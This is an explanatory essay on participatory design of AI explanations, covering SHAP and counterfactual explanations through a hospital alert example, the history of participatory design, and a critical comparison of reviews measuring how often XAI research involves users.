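# Participatory design of explanations for AI systems: what reviews show about user and community involvement

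## Explanations of AI systems and what it means to take part in designing them

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research and a set of methods that aim to make the behaviour or outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Participatory design is a way of developing technology in which the people who will use a system, or be affected by it, share in the decisions about it. In participatory design of AI explanations, people such as doctors, caseworkers, patients or benefit claimants help decide what an explanation contains and how it looks.

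A hospital runs a model that estimates each general ward patient's chance of needing intensive care within the next 24 hours. For simplicity, suppose the model uses only the patient's breathing rate and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. A 67-year-old man's score is 30%, above the 20% threshold that triggers the ward's alert. The doctor on duty, who has eleven other patients, wants to know why his score is so high before she calls the intensive care team.

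### Attributions, counterfactuals and the interface

One kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which shows how much each input contributed to the model's output. For a risk score on a doctor's screen, it might read: typical patient 8%, breathing rate +12 points, creatinine +10 points, total 30%. SHAP, a common method for producing such figures, uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, describes the values as explaining how to get from a base value, the prediction one would make knowing none of the inputs, to the model's actual output. Hospital researchers use the method on real risk scores. *Interpretable machine learning for in-hospital mortality prediction in ICU patients* has charts that break one patient's score into these contributions.

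The hospital picks a reference patient with a breathing rate of 16 and normal creatinine, for whom the model's output is 8%. Changing only the breathing rate to this man's 28 raises the output to 16%. Changing only the creatinine to his value raises it to 14%, and changing both raises it to 30%. Breathing rate therefore adds 8 percentage points if it is changed first and 16 if it is changed second, and its Shapley value is the average, +12. Creatinine adds 6 or 14, which averages to 10. With more inputs, the Shapley value is the average over every possible order.

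A doctor could easily misread that +12. If the man breathed normally, the score would drop by 16 points, to 14%, not by 12, and the +12 does not mean that slowing his breathing would make him safer. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from causal effect and call confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high. They also insist that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and they cite a comparison of six methods across four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Even with the same model, both contributions change if the man is compared with himself that morning instead of with the typical ward patient. Somebody therefore has to choose the comparison, and a ward doctor may well choose better than a programmer.

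A counterfactual explanation instead gives a change in the input that would have changed the output. In the hospital example, it might be that with a breathing rate of 21 instead of 28, the score would have been 19% and there would have been no alert. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) focuses on the smallest change that leads to a desirable outcome, but adds that several different counterfactuals may help more than the closest one, and that their relevance depends partly on whether the variable can change. For example, if the hospital's model also used age, a counterfactual about the patient being 50 could be accurate but useless to anyone on the ward.

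The doctor gets either kind of explanation through an explanation interface, meaning the text, charts and controls through which a person receives and explores it. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) treats generating an explanation and presenting it as separate stages, and the second involves many design choices. The same +12 and +10 can appear as coloured bars, a sentence, or figures that the doctor sees only if she taps the score.

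Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, worked through these choices for a real model that predicted deaths in a children's intensive care unit in Pittsburgh. They drew up five prototype displays of SHAP values. The displays used different chart types, some grouped features while others listed them singly, and one gave odds instead of probabilities. Nurses tended to want simple, static displays with information they could act on, while physicians preferred displays they could explore. Staff also asked for the baseline risk to be more prominent, since a predicted risk of 40% is more alarming when the baseline is 2%.

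### End users and affected persons

The doctor is an end user, a person who works with the system's output. The patient is an affected person because the hospital uses the output about him, though he may never see it. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), the international standard on human-centred design, makes a similar distinction. It defines users as people who operate a system, use its output or support it, and says designers should also identify other groups the system can affect, directly or indirectly.

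The doctor who uses the system and the patient it affects may want different explanations. The doctor wants to know whether to act on the score tonight. The patient, or his family, may want to know a week later why nobody acted on it the day before, and whether they have grounds to complain. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) examine how far counterfactuals help people contest algorithmic decisions. They consider the different things that can go wrong and check whether the explanation helps to detect each underlying error. In the ward case, if the creatinine result came from another patient's blood sample, a counterfactual about breathing rate would leave the mistake hidden, whereas a plain list of the inputs might expose it at once. One person can also be both a user and someone the system affects, as when managers use the alert log to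 judge how quickly the doctor responds.

### Four activities, and what a user could do in each

The ISO standard, which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025, divides human-centred design into four activities. It uses "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because it also covers other stakeholders, though in practice people often use the terms synonymously. The table applies the four activities to the ward; the last two columns are illustrations.

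| Activity | Examples of what it produces | What the doctor could do | What a former patient could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand and specify the context of use | User profiles, scenarios of present work | Let designers follow a night shift and see when she has ten seconds and when ten minutes | Describe how staff explained a sudden transfer to him |
| Specify the user requirements | Identified needs, derived requirements | Insist on a way to check a suspicious input value | Ask for a record that he can read and question |
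| Produce design solutions | Scenarios of use, rough and polished prototypes | Sketch the screen; propose the reference patient | Draft the wording a doctor would use with a family |
| Evaluate the designs against the requirements | Usability tests, field reports, user surveys | Work through old cases with the prototype | Try to find a planted error in his own record |

ISO expects teams to repeat these activities because many needs emerge only when people see a possible solution. For example, a doctor who has never seen an attribution would find it hard to specify one.

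The standard requires active user involvement, but users can meet this requirement by taking part in the design, supplying data, or judging proposed solutions. A team could therefore comply by having doctors answer questions in the first activity and test a prototype in the fourth, without letting them make any decisions in between.

### The same workshop under four names

Four terms describe ways of involving people in design, though writers do not always distinguish them. In user-centred design, designers study users' needs but make the decisions themselves. In consultation, designers ask people for their views and are free to use or ignore them. Co-design is joint creative work by designers and people not trained in design, often in workshops; *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of this kind from the design researchers Sanders and Stappers. Participatory design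 also requires that the people who will use the system or be affected by it share in the decisions.

Suppose that six doctors, four nurses and three former patients spend an afternoon drawing screens on paper with the hospital's design team. By the end, they favour a version without the bar chart, with one line on what has changed since yesterday and a printed sheet for the patient.

If the team takes the drawings as evidence of what participants need and then designs what it thinks best, the session was user-centred design. If the team treats the participants' preference as an opinion it can adopt or ignore, the session was a consultation. If the team and participants go on to develop the drawings into the actual screen together, they are co-designing, even if a manager can still cancel the patient sheet. If the hospital agreed beforehand that no screen goes live until a panel of staff and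 patients approves it, the work is participatory design. The session itself would look the same in all four cases. The labels can also overlap, since co-design describes how people work together and participatory design depends on who makes the final decision.

In *User Participation and Democracy*, Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1995) distinguish participation, which is involvement in the work of development, from influence, which is the power to make design decisions. Influence comes in degrees, and it has one limit peculiar to explanations: participants cannot decide that the model used an input it did not use. An explanation that included that input would be unfaithful, meaning it would not match what the model actually computes, however plausible readers found it.

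By this measure the Pittsburgh study was user-centred design with consultation, and Barda and colleagues called it "user-centered". Twenty-one nurses and doctors criticised the five prototypes in focus groups. The researchers, rather than the staff, then made two choices, both of which may have been sensible. Participants had mixed views on the chart, and the researchers chose one type because some participants had found the other confusing. They also left out treatment information that participants had asked for, because they assumed that the electronic health record would supply it.

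Qi and Yu (2025) report in *Participatory Design in Human-Computer Interaction* that they came across work called participatory design in which people served only as testers and had no part in design decisions. They note that the term has no universally accepted definition, but they find broad agreement on core principles, which they group as cooperation, political commitment, mutual learning and creativity.

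### Where participatory design came from

Participatory design has had a political commitment from the beginning. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to study the computer systems that employers were introducing in its members' workplaces. Its leaders and members worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, whom Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, also credit as co-developer of the first object-oriented programming language. In 1975 a national agreement between unions and employers required managers to tell shop stewards about new systems before putting decisions into effect, and to do so in language that non-specialists could understand. This requirement to explain systems came decades before XAI. The Norwegian Working Environment Act of 1977 emphasised workers' participation in design. Swedish and Danish projects also took up the approach,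 including DEMOS from 1975 and UTOPIA from 1981.

A locomotive repair shop in the Swedish town of Örebro, one of the DEMOS sites, is close to a real version of the workshop with four names. Management was introducing a planning system that broke repairs down into steps as small as removing a washer and bolt, and it put at least one union representative on each project group. Ehn writes in *Scandinavian Design* that the union's chance of influencing the design through those seats was "more or less illusory", because the question of how the shop would plan its work never reached the agenda. The union then ran its own investigation with outside researchers and demanded a halt until the two sides had an agreement, and management accepted. New planning groups followed, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician. Workers had taken part in the earlier groups too, but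 in the new ones the repair workers did the design work in practice, and a technical specialist who checked their proposals made only minor adjustments.

### Two reasons to take part, and the evidence each one needs

Two reasons for participation recur in this history. The first is that people know things about their work that designers do not, and often cannot put them into words. In UTOPIA, graphic workers and researchers set out to design software for newspaper page make-up. They made almost no progress with abstract system descriptions. Mock-ups, including paper boxes that stood for a mouse and a laser printer, worked better because the workers could show their craft by doing it. Similarly, hospital staff in Pittsburgh told Barda and colleagues that a high predicted risk driven by a low score on a coma scale would worry them less if the patient was sedated and paralysed at the time. A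 programmer could not learn this from the coma scores alone.

The other reason is democratic. People have a right to a say in what affects them, even if they know nothing that the designers don't. In the Scandinavian projects, these people were employees. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, extend this right to everyone who uses AI or lives with its consequences, which on the ward includes the patient. Bjerknes and Bratteteig list another common reason, that participation gives people realistic expectations and lowers their resistance to change. On its own, this is a doubtful aim for explanations, since a doctor who more readily accepts a wrong score is worse off.

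The knowledge reason is a prediction about the product, so a hospital can test it. It could give some doctors the screen from the workshop and others a screen that the design team made alone, then compare their decisions on the same cases. If the workshop's screen does no better, the knowledge reason has failed in that project. That result would not affect the democratic reason, which calls for evidence about the process: which decisions were open, who made them, and who was missing. Bratteteig and Wagner (2014) look at decision-making when they ask how participatory a project is, and *What is a participatory design result?* adds the question of whether users recognise their own contribution in the result. Bossen, Dindler and Iversen, in *Evaluation in participatory design*, name four central aims (mutual learning, empowerment, democracy and workplace quality), none of which a test of doctors'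 accuracy would measure.

Even people who support participation for democratic reasons disagree about what counts as success. Martine (2012), in *The Importance of Describing Participatory Design in the Making*, sets out two rival criteria. By the first, a project succeeds when representatives of all the affected groups arrive at a prototype that satisfies everybody. By the second, it succeeds when the groups with the least power decide for themselves which tools they need. On the ward, patients might decide that they want no score at all. Martine does not choose between the criteria and points out that both face the difficulty of deciding who belongs to which group.

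UTOPIA had that problem. Ehn argues that the project clearly showed that new technology could improve graphic workers' skills, which supports the knowledge reason, although the vendor ran short of capital before the system became a commercial product. Bjerknes and Bratteteig judge the project by who had a voice in it, and they are much more critical. They argue that it served one skilled trade at the expense of others in the composing room, such as the women who typed in the journalists' text. They also hold that a design process adds to workplace democracy only if the organisation is willing to introduce what the participants designed, and that otherwise it remains "a pleasant experiment". By that standard, if the hospital never introduces the screen that its panel approved, the panel has had no influence, even if the screen did well in the trial.

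## How often explainable AI research involves people, and at what stage

Judging by published research, a hospital that let a panel of staff and patients approve its alert screen would be doing something rare, but it is harder to say how rare. Published figures for how often explainable AI (XAI) research involves people range from under 1% to about 85%, and they mostly measure different things. One is whether researchers tested the explanation on people, for instance by having doctors work through old cases with a finished prototype. Another is whether they asked people what they needed before the design began, perhaps by following a night shift. A third is whether people helped to make the explanation, for example by sketching the screen or choosing the reference patient. A project can do any one of these without the other two, so the figure for one is a poor guide to the others.

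### Tests on people

The lowest figure is 0.70%, from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), which found human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (XAI). The team spent three months with a professional librarian refining searches of Scopus, a database of research publications and preprints. The first search collected the 18,254 papers, whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" within a word of "AI" or "machine learning". It excluded review articles, workshop papers and anything not in English. The second search kept the 253 papers whose title or abstract also had "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people with a background in XAI scored these by hand, set 16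 aside as off topic and found no human evaluation in another 109, which left the 128.

A paper passed if it included any human experiment on the method it proposed. In many of the papers that passed, participants were asked little more than whether they found the output explainable, and 13 did not report how many people took part. Some papers failed because their authors believed their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment. Others proposed a framework but never tried it on anyone. Others trained a model on data from people, or compared its output with labels people had supplied, but did not show anyone the explanation.

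The result surprised the team. Suh told her employer, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that they had expected 40%, or 30% on a pessimistic view. (The laboratory's article gives 126 papers instead of 128, and the paper's own subtotals for publications and preprints add up to 21 fewer than 18,254. Neither slip changes the percentage noticeably.)

Their expectation was reasonable, because reviews of smaller sets of papers had found much higher rates. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 300 papers from leading AI conferences. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look convincing, and 58% had some quantitative evaluation. Quantitative evaluation doesn't always involve people, since a computer can measure how closely an explanation matches the model. About one in five papers tested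 explanations with users.

The still smaller reviews that Suh and colleagues cite vary widely in their results. Miller and colleagues found no empirical testing in 23 papers from a 2017 workshop. Wells and Bednarz found user testing in eight of 25 papers (32%) on explaining reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, add a review by Anjomshoae and colleagues in which 59% of 62 studies had a user evaluation. They also mention that Adadi and Berrada found only 5% of 381 papers to be explicitly about evaluation. That figure is not comparable with the others, because a paper can test an explanation on users without evaluation being its subject.

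The rates for testing range from 0% to 59%, and much of that spread is to be expected from small sets of papers drawn from different parts of the field. The almost thirtyfold gap between one in five and 0.7% is harder to explain this way, because both figures come from large reviews.

### Involvement before and during the design

In *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024) examined how researchers involve people, so they included only papers that reported at least one user study, whether to gather requirements, design with participants or evaluate. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) for papers dated between January 2000 and May 2022, with "XAI" or a similar term in the abstract and "participant" or "user" somewhere in the text. The search returned 96 papers, and 53 of them passed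 the screening.

Nguyen and colleagues then used the ISO standard's framework to record whether people took part in analysis (studying users and their context), producing design solutions, or evaluation. They did not code the specification of requirements because they considered it a result of analysis that involved no actions of its own. People took part in evaluation in 45 of the 53 papers (84.9%) and in analysis in 15 (28.3%). Nine papers (17%) involved people in both.

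Nguyen and colleagues' paper-by-paper list includes six papers (11.3%) in which people helped produce the design.

| Activities in which people took part | Papers |
|---|---|
| Evaluation only | 34 |
| Analysis and evaluation | 7 |
| Analysis only | 6 |
| Production only | 2 |
| Production and evaluation | 2 |
| Analysis, production and evaluation | 2 |

Almost two thirds of the 53 papers involved people only in evaluation, and two involved them throughout. In the two "production only" papers, by contrast, people helped to make an explanation, but the papers do not report testing it on anyone.

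Nguyen and colleagues find the 17% disappointing because they read human-centred design as requiring people in both analysis and evaluation. The six papers matter more for participatory design, but even they should be interpreted with some care. For example, the paper by Ehsan and colleagues is one of the two that involved people in all three activities, but all of its participants had a background in machine learning or AI. In the ward example, that would be closer to programmers helping programmers than to a nurse helping to choose the chart.

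These counts are out of date because the search ended in May 2022, when the field was growing fast. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, counted 46 XAI user studies from 2020 and 84 from 2021. Many more have appeared since, and a newer review could check whether they involve people at an earlier stage.

The cross-domain reviews of 2025 and 2026 give only indirect evidence of how often explainable AI research involves people, and at what stage. The closest in subject is by Cappuccio and colleagues, who searched three databases between June and December 2024 and revised their review in 2026. They started with 7,084 records, cut them to 5,072 by removing duplicates and applying criteria such as date, language and quality of venue, and finished with 146 papers. Every paper had to include a user study as part of its evaluation.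 Their table of study types lists 53 controlled experiments, 28 interviews, 18 user observations, 15 usability studies and 10 surveys, but only 4 focus groups. It has no row for co-design, though they mention co-design sessions with AI experts. They list the interviews as ways of evaluating an interface, so the count of 28 doesn't show whether researchers asked users what they needed before designing one.

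Cappuccio and colleagues name the limited adoption of co-design and focus groups as a key challenge for the field. They may well be right, but the papers they reviewed are weak evidence for this because of how they were selected. The review excluded papers without an evaluation, even if they described a design workshop in detail. It also excluded posters, extended abstracts and workshop proposals, where one might expect to find early design work.

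Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, searched eight databases, most recently in January 2024, and kept 100 articles reporting 121 studies with real users. Of these studies, 65 were quantitative (46 experiments and 19 surveys), 20 were qualitative (almost all interviews) and 36 were mixed. Zhang and colleagues name only one workshop among the qualitative studies. This is consistent with joint design work remaining rare, but interviews can take place at any stage, and the review does not sort its studies by stage.

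Mangold and colleagues reviewed 65 user studies, mainly to classify what researchers measured and to draw up design goals for novices and for people who work with data. They describe a common process in which each design cycle ends with an evaluation, and they conclude that designers should settle human-centred goals before development begins. But their proposed goals come from the research literature, so a team could adopt them without speaking to any users. Nobody seems to have repeated Nguyen and colleagues' count by stage for the later literature across all fields, though reviewers of hospital decision support have made their own counts.

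What researchers recommend differs from what they do. In *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 330 design principles from 35 papers that appeared before November 2023. The largest group, 137 principles, concerns the explanations themselves and the algorithms that generate them. Only 11 principles (3.3%) call for involving users and stakeholders in the design, but that is slightly more than the 7 that call for evaluation. In the papers that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, by contrast, evaluation outnumbers joint production by more than seven to one. A tally of principles is a crude measure, since a forceful paragraph on user involvement counts once and a list of six chart types might count six times. Even so, researchers appear to know that they are supposed to involve people earlier.

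### Why 0.7% and 84.9% do not conflict

Suh and colleagues counted tests among all the XAI papers their search could find, while Nguyen and colleagues counted them only among papers chosen because people had taken part in some way. The percentage Nguyen and colleagues found was therefore bound to be high, even if only a handful of XAI papers had ever involved anyone.

| Review | Where the papers came from | What got a paper in | Papers | Share that tested on people |
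|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Scopus, about a decade | XAI terms in title or abstract | 18,254, of which 253 read | 0.7% |
| Nauta and colleagues | Leading AI conferences | XAI as subject | About 300 | About 20% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | ACM library, 2000 to May 2022 | A user study of any kind | 53 | 84.9% |
| Cappuccio and colleagues | ACM, IEEE and Scopus, from 2013 | A user study in the evaluation | 146 | 100%, by the selection rule |

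The 100% in the last row results from the selection rule in Cappuccio and colleagues' review, so it doesn't show that all explanation interfaces go through user testing. The same caution applies to the 84.9% from Nguyen and colleagues, where the rule is looser and easier to overlook. Their review shows how involvement is divided between the stages when there is some. Only the first two rows can show how often research involves people at all, because only their denominators include papers that involved no people.

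### Studies that a keyword search misses

A serious objection to the 0.7% is that Suh and colleagues' second search did not include "user study", the usual name for what they were looking for, or "participant" or "survey". The search would have excluded an abstract that read "in a user study with 40 nurses, our display reduced errors" before anybody opened the paper. It would also have excluded an abstract that said researchers "evaluated the display with users", because it required "user" to come first.

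Other reviewers' totals suggest that this happened often. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) did include "user study" and "participant" in its search terms, and found 97 papers that had assessed explanations with human subjects. Peters and Carman searched Scopus, Web of Science and the preprint literature in July 2022 and found 220 papers with XAI user studies, even after excluding studies with five or fewer participants. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues analysed 607 in their position paper *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (2025). Each team defined XAI and user studies differently. Peters and Carman, for instance, counted any study that surveyed people about explanations of automated processing, whether or not it tested a new method. Still, the total must be far higher than 128. If all 607 papers were among the 18,254, which is uncertain, the share would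 be 3.3%.

Suh and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem and point out that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, the rate would still be only 7%. That is a fair defence of the claim that tests are uncommon, but not of the exact rate they reported, and a factor of ten is only a guess at how wrong the search might be. The laboratory's librarian, Nora Smith, said that a documented search gets only one attempt, so it needs to be a good one.

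Suh and colleagues also misinterpret their result. They conclude that fewer than eight in a thousand XAI papers with no explicit mention of people offer evidence from a human evaluation, but their method cannot support any claim about such papers. All 128 papers they found with such evidence were among the 253 whose title or abstract mentioned people using the search terms. The team did not open the other 18,001, so dividing 128 by 18,254 assumes that none of those contained a human evaluation. The 0.7% is therefore a minimum, and the paper gives no evidence of how much higher the true share may be.

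Reading a random sample of the 18,001 unopened papers would have settled most of this. If the team had read 300 and found no tests on people, they could have been about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unopened papers contained one, by the usual rule of dividing three by the sample size. If 15 of the 300 had contained a test, the team could have estimated that they had missed about 900 studies and that the overall rate was between 5% and 6%. Anyone can still do this, since Suh and colleagues published their full search terms.

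The team read the 253 papers and found that 46% of the on-topic ones had no human evaluation. This is not the share of papers that claimed a human evaluation but lacked one, because the search terms also matched abstracts that made no such claim. "Human feedback", for example, is also the name of a kind of training data, so an abstract can mention it without claiming that anyone will see an explanation. Some of the 109 papers without a human evaluation were of this kind.

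### Work that nobody wrote up

Besides the published studies that the search missed, some involvement is never reported. This matters more for the early stages than for testing, because an experiment produces results that authors can put in a table. A few conversations with a ward sister before the project started may have shaped the whole display but go unmentioned in a short conference paper about an algorithm.

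Suh and colleagues found a small number of papers describing models developed with help from experts in the field of application but not formally evaluated with those experts or anyone else. All of these papers scored 0, which is correct for a measure of testing. The 0.7% figure would therefore miss co-design even if it were common, so it is not evidence that users have no part in design.

Nguyen and colleagues coded papers rather than projects, which adds to the problem because a project may produce several papers. If a team publishes its interviews with doctors in one paper and its experiment in another, the first counts as "analysis only" and the second as "evaluation only", though the project did both. Some of the six "analysis only" papers in their set may well have been followed by a paper reporting an evaluation. The share of projects that included both analysis and evaluation is therefore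 probably higher than the 17% found for papers.

Companies publish very little about their design work, so researchers have to ask them about it. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) compared 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations with commercial practice, using a survey of 130 AI practitioners and ten interviews, and reports disconnects between the guidance and practice. The study covered AI development in general, so it doesn't measure how often companies involve people in designing explanations. Its findings do make it doubtful that companies are doing all the participatory work missing from the journals.

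Some papers may have involved users in design without reporting it. Peters and Carman considered a similar possibility when 88% of the quantitative studies they reviewed reported no power analysis, the calculation of how many participants an experiment needs. They thought it unlikely that researchers had done the calculation and left it out, since authors have every reason to mention a strength. The same reasoning works reasonably well for co-design in a paper about human-centred explanations, where readers and reviewers would count it in the authors' favour, but less well for a paper about an algorithm, where space is short and reviewers may not care. The technical literature could therefore leave out a fair amount of informal advice from users. Non-reporting is a much less convincing explanation for why 47 of Nguyen and colleagues' 53 papers, all of them with user studies, show nobody outside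 the team helping to make the design.

### Papers that never needed users

The remaining objection is that the denominator, 18,254 papers, includes some that don't need a user study. For example, a paper might present a way to compute Shapley values ten times faster. It would need a proof or a set of timings, but a user study would add nothing, because the doctor on the ward would see the same +12 and +10 as before, only sooner. The paper would still count as one that failed to test on humans.

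Suh and colleagues accept a version of this point. Papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, they agree, probably do not need a broad test of whether people understand them, because experts can check the discovered principles directly. They believe such papers are a small minority but have not counted them. They also do not discuss how many papers are purely about method, and there may be a great many. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, by Srinivas, describes how he and his colleagues used a language model to survey XAI papers at the three main machine-learning conferences. Most of the accepted papers proposed new methods, and very few dealt with applications, evaluation or definitions. Srinivas finds this worrying. It also means that a large part of the denominator may be papers written without a particular reader in mind.

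Whether a paper needs to test its explanations with people depends on what it claims. Computational tests can support a claim that an attribution method is faster or more faithful, but a claim that doctors will understand a model needs evidence from doctors. Many authors skip that evidence by arguing that their model is simple enough to be inherently interpretable. Nauta and colleagues cite two replies. Lipton observes that even a transparent model can become uninterpretable once it is too large for a person to hold in mind, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that supposedly interpretable models should meet the same standards as any other. A decision tree with three branches is easy to follow, for example, but one with four thousand is too large for a busy clinician to use, even though every branch can be inspected.

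Suh and colleagues compare the field to a pharmaceutical company, which would never distribute a new drug without clinical trials, however sure it was of the biology. The comparison is good, but it does not quite support their percentage. Most pharmacology papers do not report a clinical trial either, because a trial is required to sell a drug, not to publish the chemistry. By the same reasoning, the relevant figure is the share of explanation methods in actual use that have been properly tested, and one good study of a SHAP display could cover hundreds of papers that rely on SHAP. However, test results carry over to new settings less well for explanations than for drugs. Nguyen and colleagues stress that explanations depend on context and user group, so a display that helped nurses in a children's intensive care unit might confuse a caseworker. How much testing the field needs therefore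 depends on how far results from one setting apply to another, which is an empirical question.

If the objection is largely right and half of the 18,254 papers made no claim about human understanding, excluding them would raise the rate from 3.3% to 6.7%, with Pičulin and colleagues' 607 studies as the numerator. Reaching the one in five that Nauta and colleagues found would require excluding five of every six papers. Testing with people would still not be normal practice in either case.

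The objection also has much less force against the counts by stage, because Nguyen and colleagues had already removed every paper without a user study, which rules out cases like the faster algorithm. Their set does include many general experiments on how people respond to explanations, often with members of the public. Of the 34 papers that involved people only in evaluation, 18 drew on general participants alone, and it is not obvious who should have co-designed such experiments, or why. A fairer group is the 22 papers whose participants included people from the field in which the system would be used. Five of these (23%) involved people in producing the design, compared with one of the other 31. Joint production is therefore about twice as common where there is an identifiable group of users as in the set as a whole, but half of the 22 papers still brought people in only at the evaluation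 stage. These numbers are small, and coding two or three papers differently would shift them noticeably.

### The form of the claim that survives

Most XAI papers report no test of their explanations on people. Even in Nauta and colleagues' set from leading conferences, about four in five had none. Suh and colleagues found such tests in fewer than 1% of XAI papers, but that share is a minimum rather than an estimate, because their search missed the most common name for the work.

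The claim about the earlier stages is better supported, because it holds even if we assume a high rate of testing. For every 45 papers with an evaluation, Nguyen and colleagues' set had 15 in which people took part in analysis and 6 in which they took part in production. The table below applies those proportions to three possible rates of testing: Suh and colleagues' minimum, the 3.3% that follows from Pičulin and colleagues' total, and Nauta and colleagues' one in five.

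| Of every 1,000 XAI papers | If 0.7% test | If 3.3% test | If 20% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested the explanation on people | 7 | 33 | 200 |
| Studied users or their context beforehand | 2 | 11 | 67 |
| Had people help to produce the design | 1 | 4 | 27 |

These figures combine results from searches that do not match, so only their rough size is reliable. The proportions come from a library where researchers in human-computer interaction publish, and they are more likely than most to involve people early, which would make the lower two rows too high. On the other hand, the proportions date from before June 2022, and practice may have improved since then, though only a large improvement would matter. Even in the right-hand column, fewer than 3 papers in 100 had people help to make the explanation, and doubling that would give about 5.

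Nobody has counted how often participants had the power to decide anything. Nguyen and colleagues recorded whether people took part in producing a design. Cappuccio and colleagues compared the papers they reviewed on 13 dimensions, none of which concerns who made the decisions. Neither review can therefore distinguish a panel that could block a ward's new screen from an afternoon workshop whose drawings the design team later threw away.

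## User involvement in hospital decision support

Reviewers have studied who helps design AI tools, at what stage and by what means, more closely in hospitals than in other settings. The hospital tools are clinical decision support systems, such as the ward's 24-hour alert, which advise staff about a particular patient. The reviews give a fairly good picture of who took part but contain much less about what those people decided, largely because the original papers seldom report it.

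### Eleven explainable tools in development

*User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2025) is a scoping review, a type of review that maps what researchers have studied and how, usually without pooling the results. It covers 11 studies of explainable tools still in development for hospitals. In all 11, staff commented on or tested a prototype, and in four they had also contributed before the design began. Most participants were doctors, and nurses took part in four studies.

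Some teams involved very few users early on. An American team building a dashboard to predict complications after surgery held focus groups with 21 doctors and anaesthetic nurses, and a Canadian team working on COVID-19 severity began with seven doctors. Of the other two teams, one in China interviewed two senior doctors, and one in Denmark involved two cardiologists in observations and co-design workshops. Two doctors may not represent everyone who will use the system. Van Dort and colleagues cite earlier research in which senior and junior doctors used decision support differently, and the doctor who gets an alert at night may well be a junior one.

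Four studies asked staff about different explanation techniques, though one of them, the Pittsburgh study, compared five displays that all showed SHAP values. The review's table lists four other studies as involving staff early, although its abstract seems to describe the same four. So no paper in the set reports both asking staff what they needed before design began and later asking them to compare kinds of explanation.

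None of the 11 papers examined how the researchers themselves may have influenced the findings (reflexivity). This is a weakness when the person leading the focus group also built the tool, because a nurse may not want to tell that person it is useless. Five papers were also unclear about how participants were recruited.

Van Dort and colleagues warn that some teams may have involved users earlier but not published that work, or published it separately. This is more likely to matter because their review excluded studies carried out before system development. One of the 11 looks like such a case. The review's table shows no early involvement for the 2023 paper by Helman and colleagues, on a display for unstable intensive care patients, but the same three lead authors had published a paper in 2022 on engaging clinicians early in the development of a bedside alert display.

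### Who took part in the larger set

*Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, October 2026) is a much larger review. It covers AI decision support for clinical staff in general, including tools for general practice and tools that provide no explanations. The reviewers screened 4,318 records from 2012 to February 2026, read 64 papers in full and included 37. They accepted studies in which staff were only consulted, because few papers described their work as participatory.

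Eight of the 37 studies used terms such as co-design, co-creation or participatory design, and 15 described their approach as user-centred or iterative. Rambach and colleagues caution that these labels did not consistently match what participants did. Several studies involved participants mainly through an interview, a focus group or a usability test.

Based on the studies the review cites for each profession, doctors took part in at least 29 of the 37 studies, nurses in 16 and therapists in five. Doctors and nurses were also the main participants in the design phases, while some needs assessments and evaluations involved a wider range of staff. In most cases, the participants were the tool's intended users. That is reasonable for a tool that affects only the doctors who use it, but many tools also change the work of people who never use them.

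Rambach and colleagues argue that leaving nurses out can distort the data as well as the display. Nurses often notice small changes in behaviour that hospital records do not always capture in a form a model can use. For example, a nurse might write "not himself tonight" in the notes of a patient whose breathing rate and creatinine are still normal. The model would miss this warning, and a design team without nurses might never learn of it. The argument is plausible, but the 37 studies do not test it.

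Neither review is complete. Only one of the 11 papers in Van Dort and colleagues' review, the one from China, is among the larger review's 37, although the larger review searched the same years and its criteria look broad enough to include most of the others. The Danish project is missing from the 37 despite its co-design workshops. The reviewers may have excluded some of the absent papers for lacking a participatory element, but so small an overlap suggests that both reviews miss many relevant studies. A figure such as "eight of 37" therefore describes the papers that one team found, and applying the percentage to the whole field would be risky.

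### What participation changed

In six studies, staff helped identify variables for training the model, and in 19 they helped judge the data's relevance or limits, for example by pointing out incomplete records, wrong inputs or unreliable labels. Therapists in one rehabilitation project annotated the data themselves, and nurses in another study helped develop the labelling software.

Participants were much less involved in the models. Developers mostly chose the algorithm and decided how the model worked, and Rambach and colleagues describe staff contributions as limited to "secondary technical levels". That description understates how much the choice of variables matters for explanations. Staff in Pittsburgh, for example, read coma scores differently in sedated patients. If staff like them persuade a team to add sedation to the inputs, they change what every faithful explanation can contain,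 which choosing a different chart could not do.

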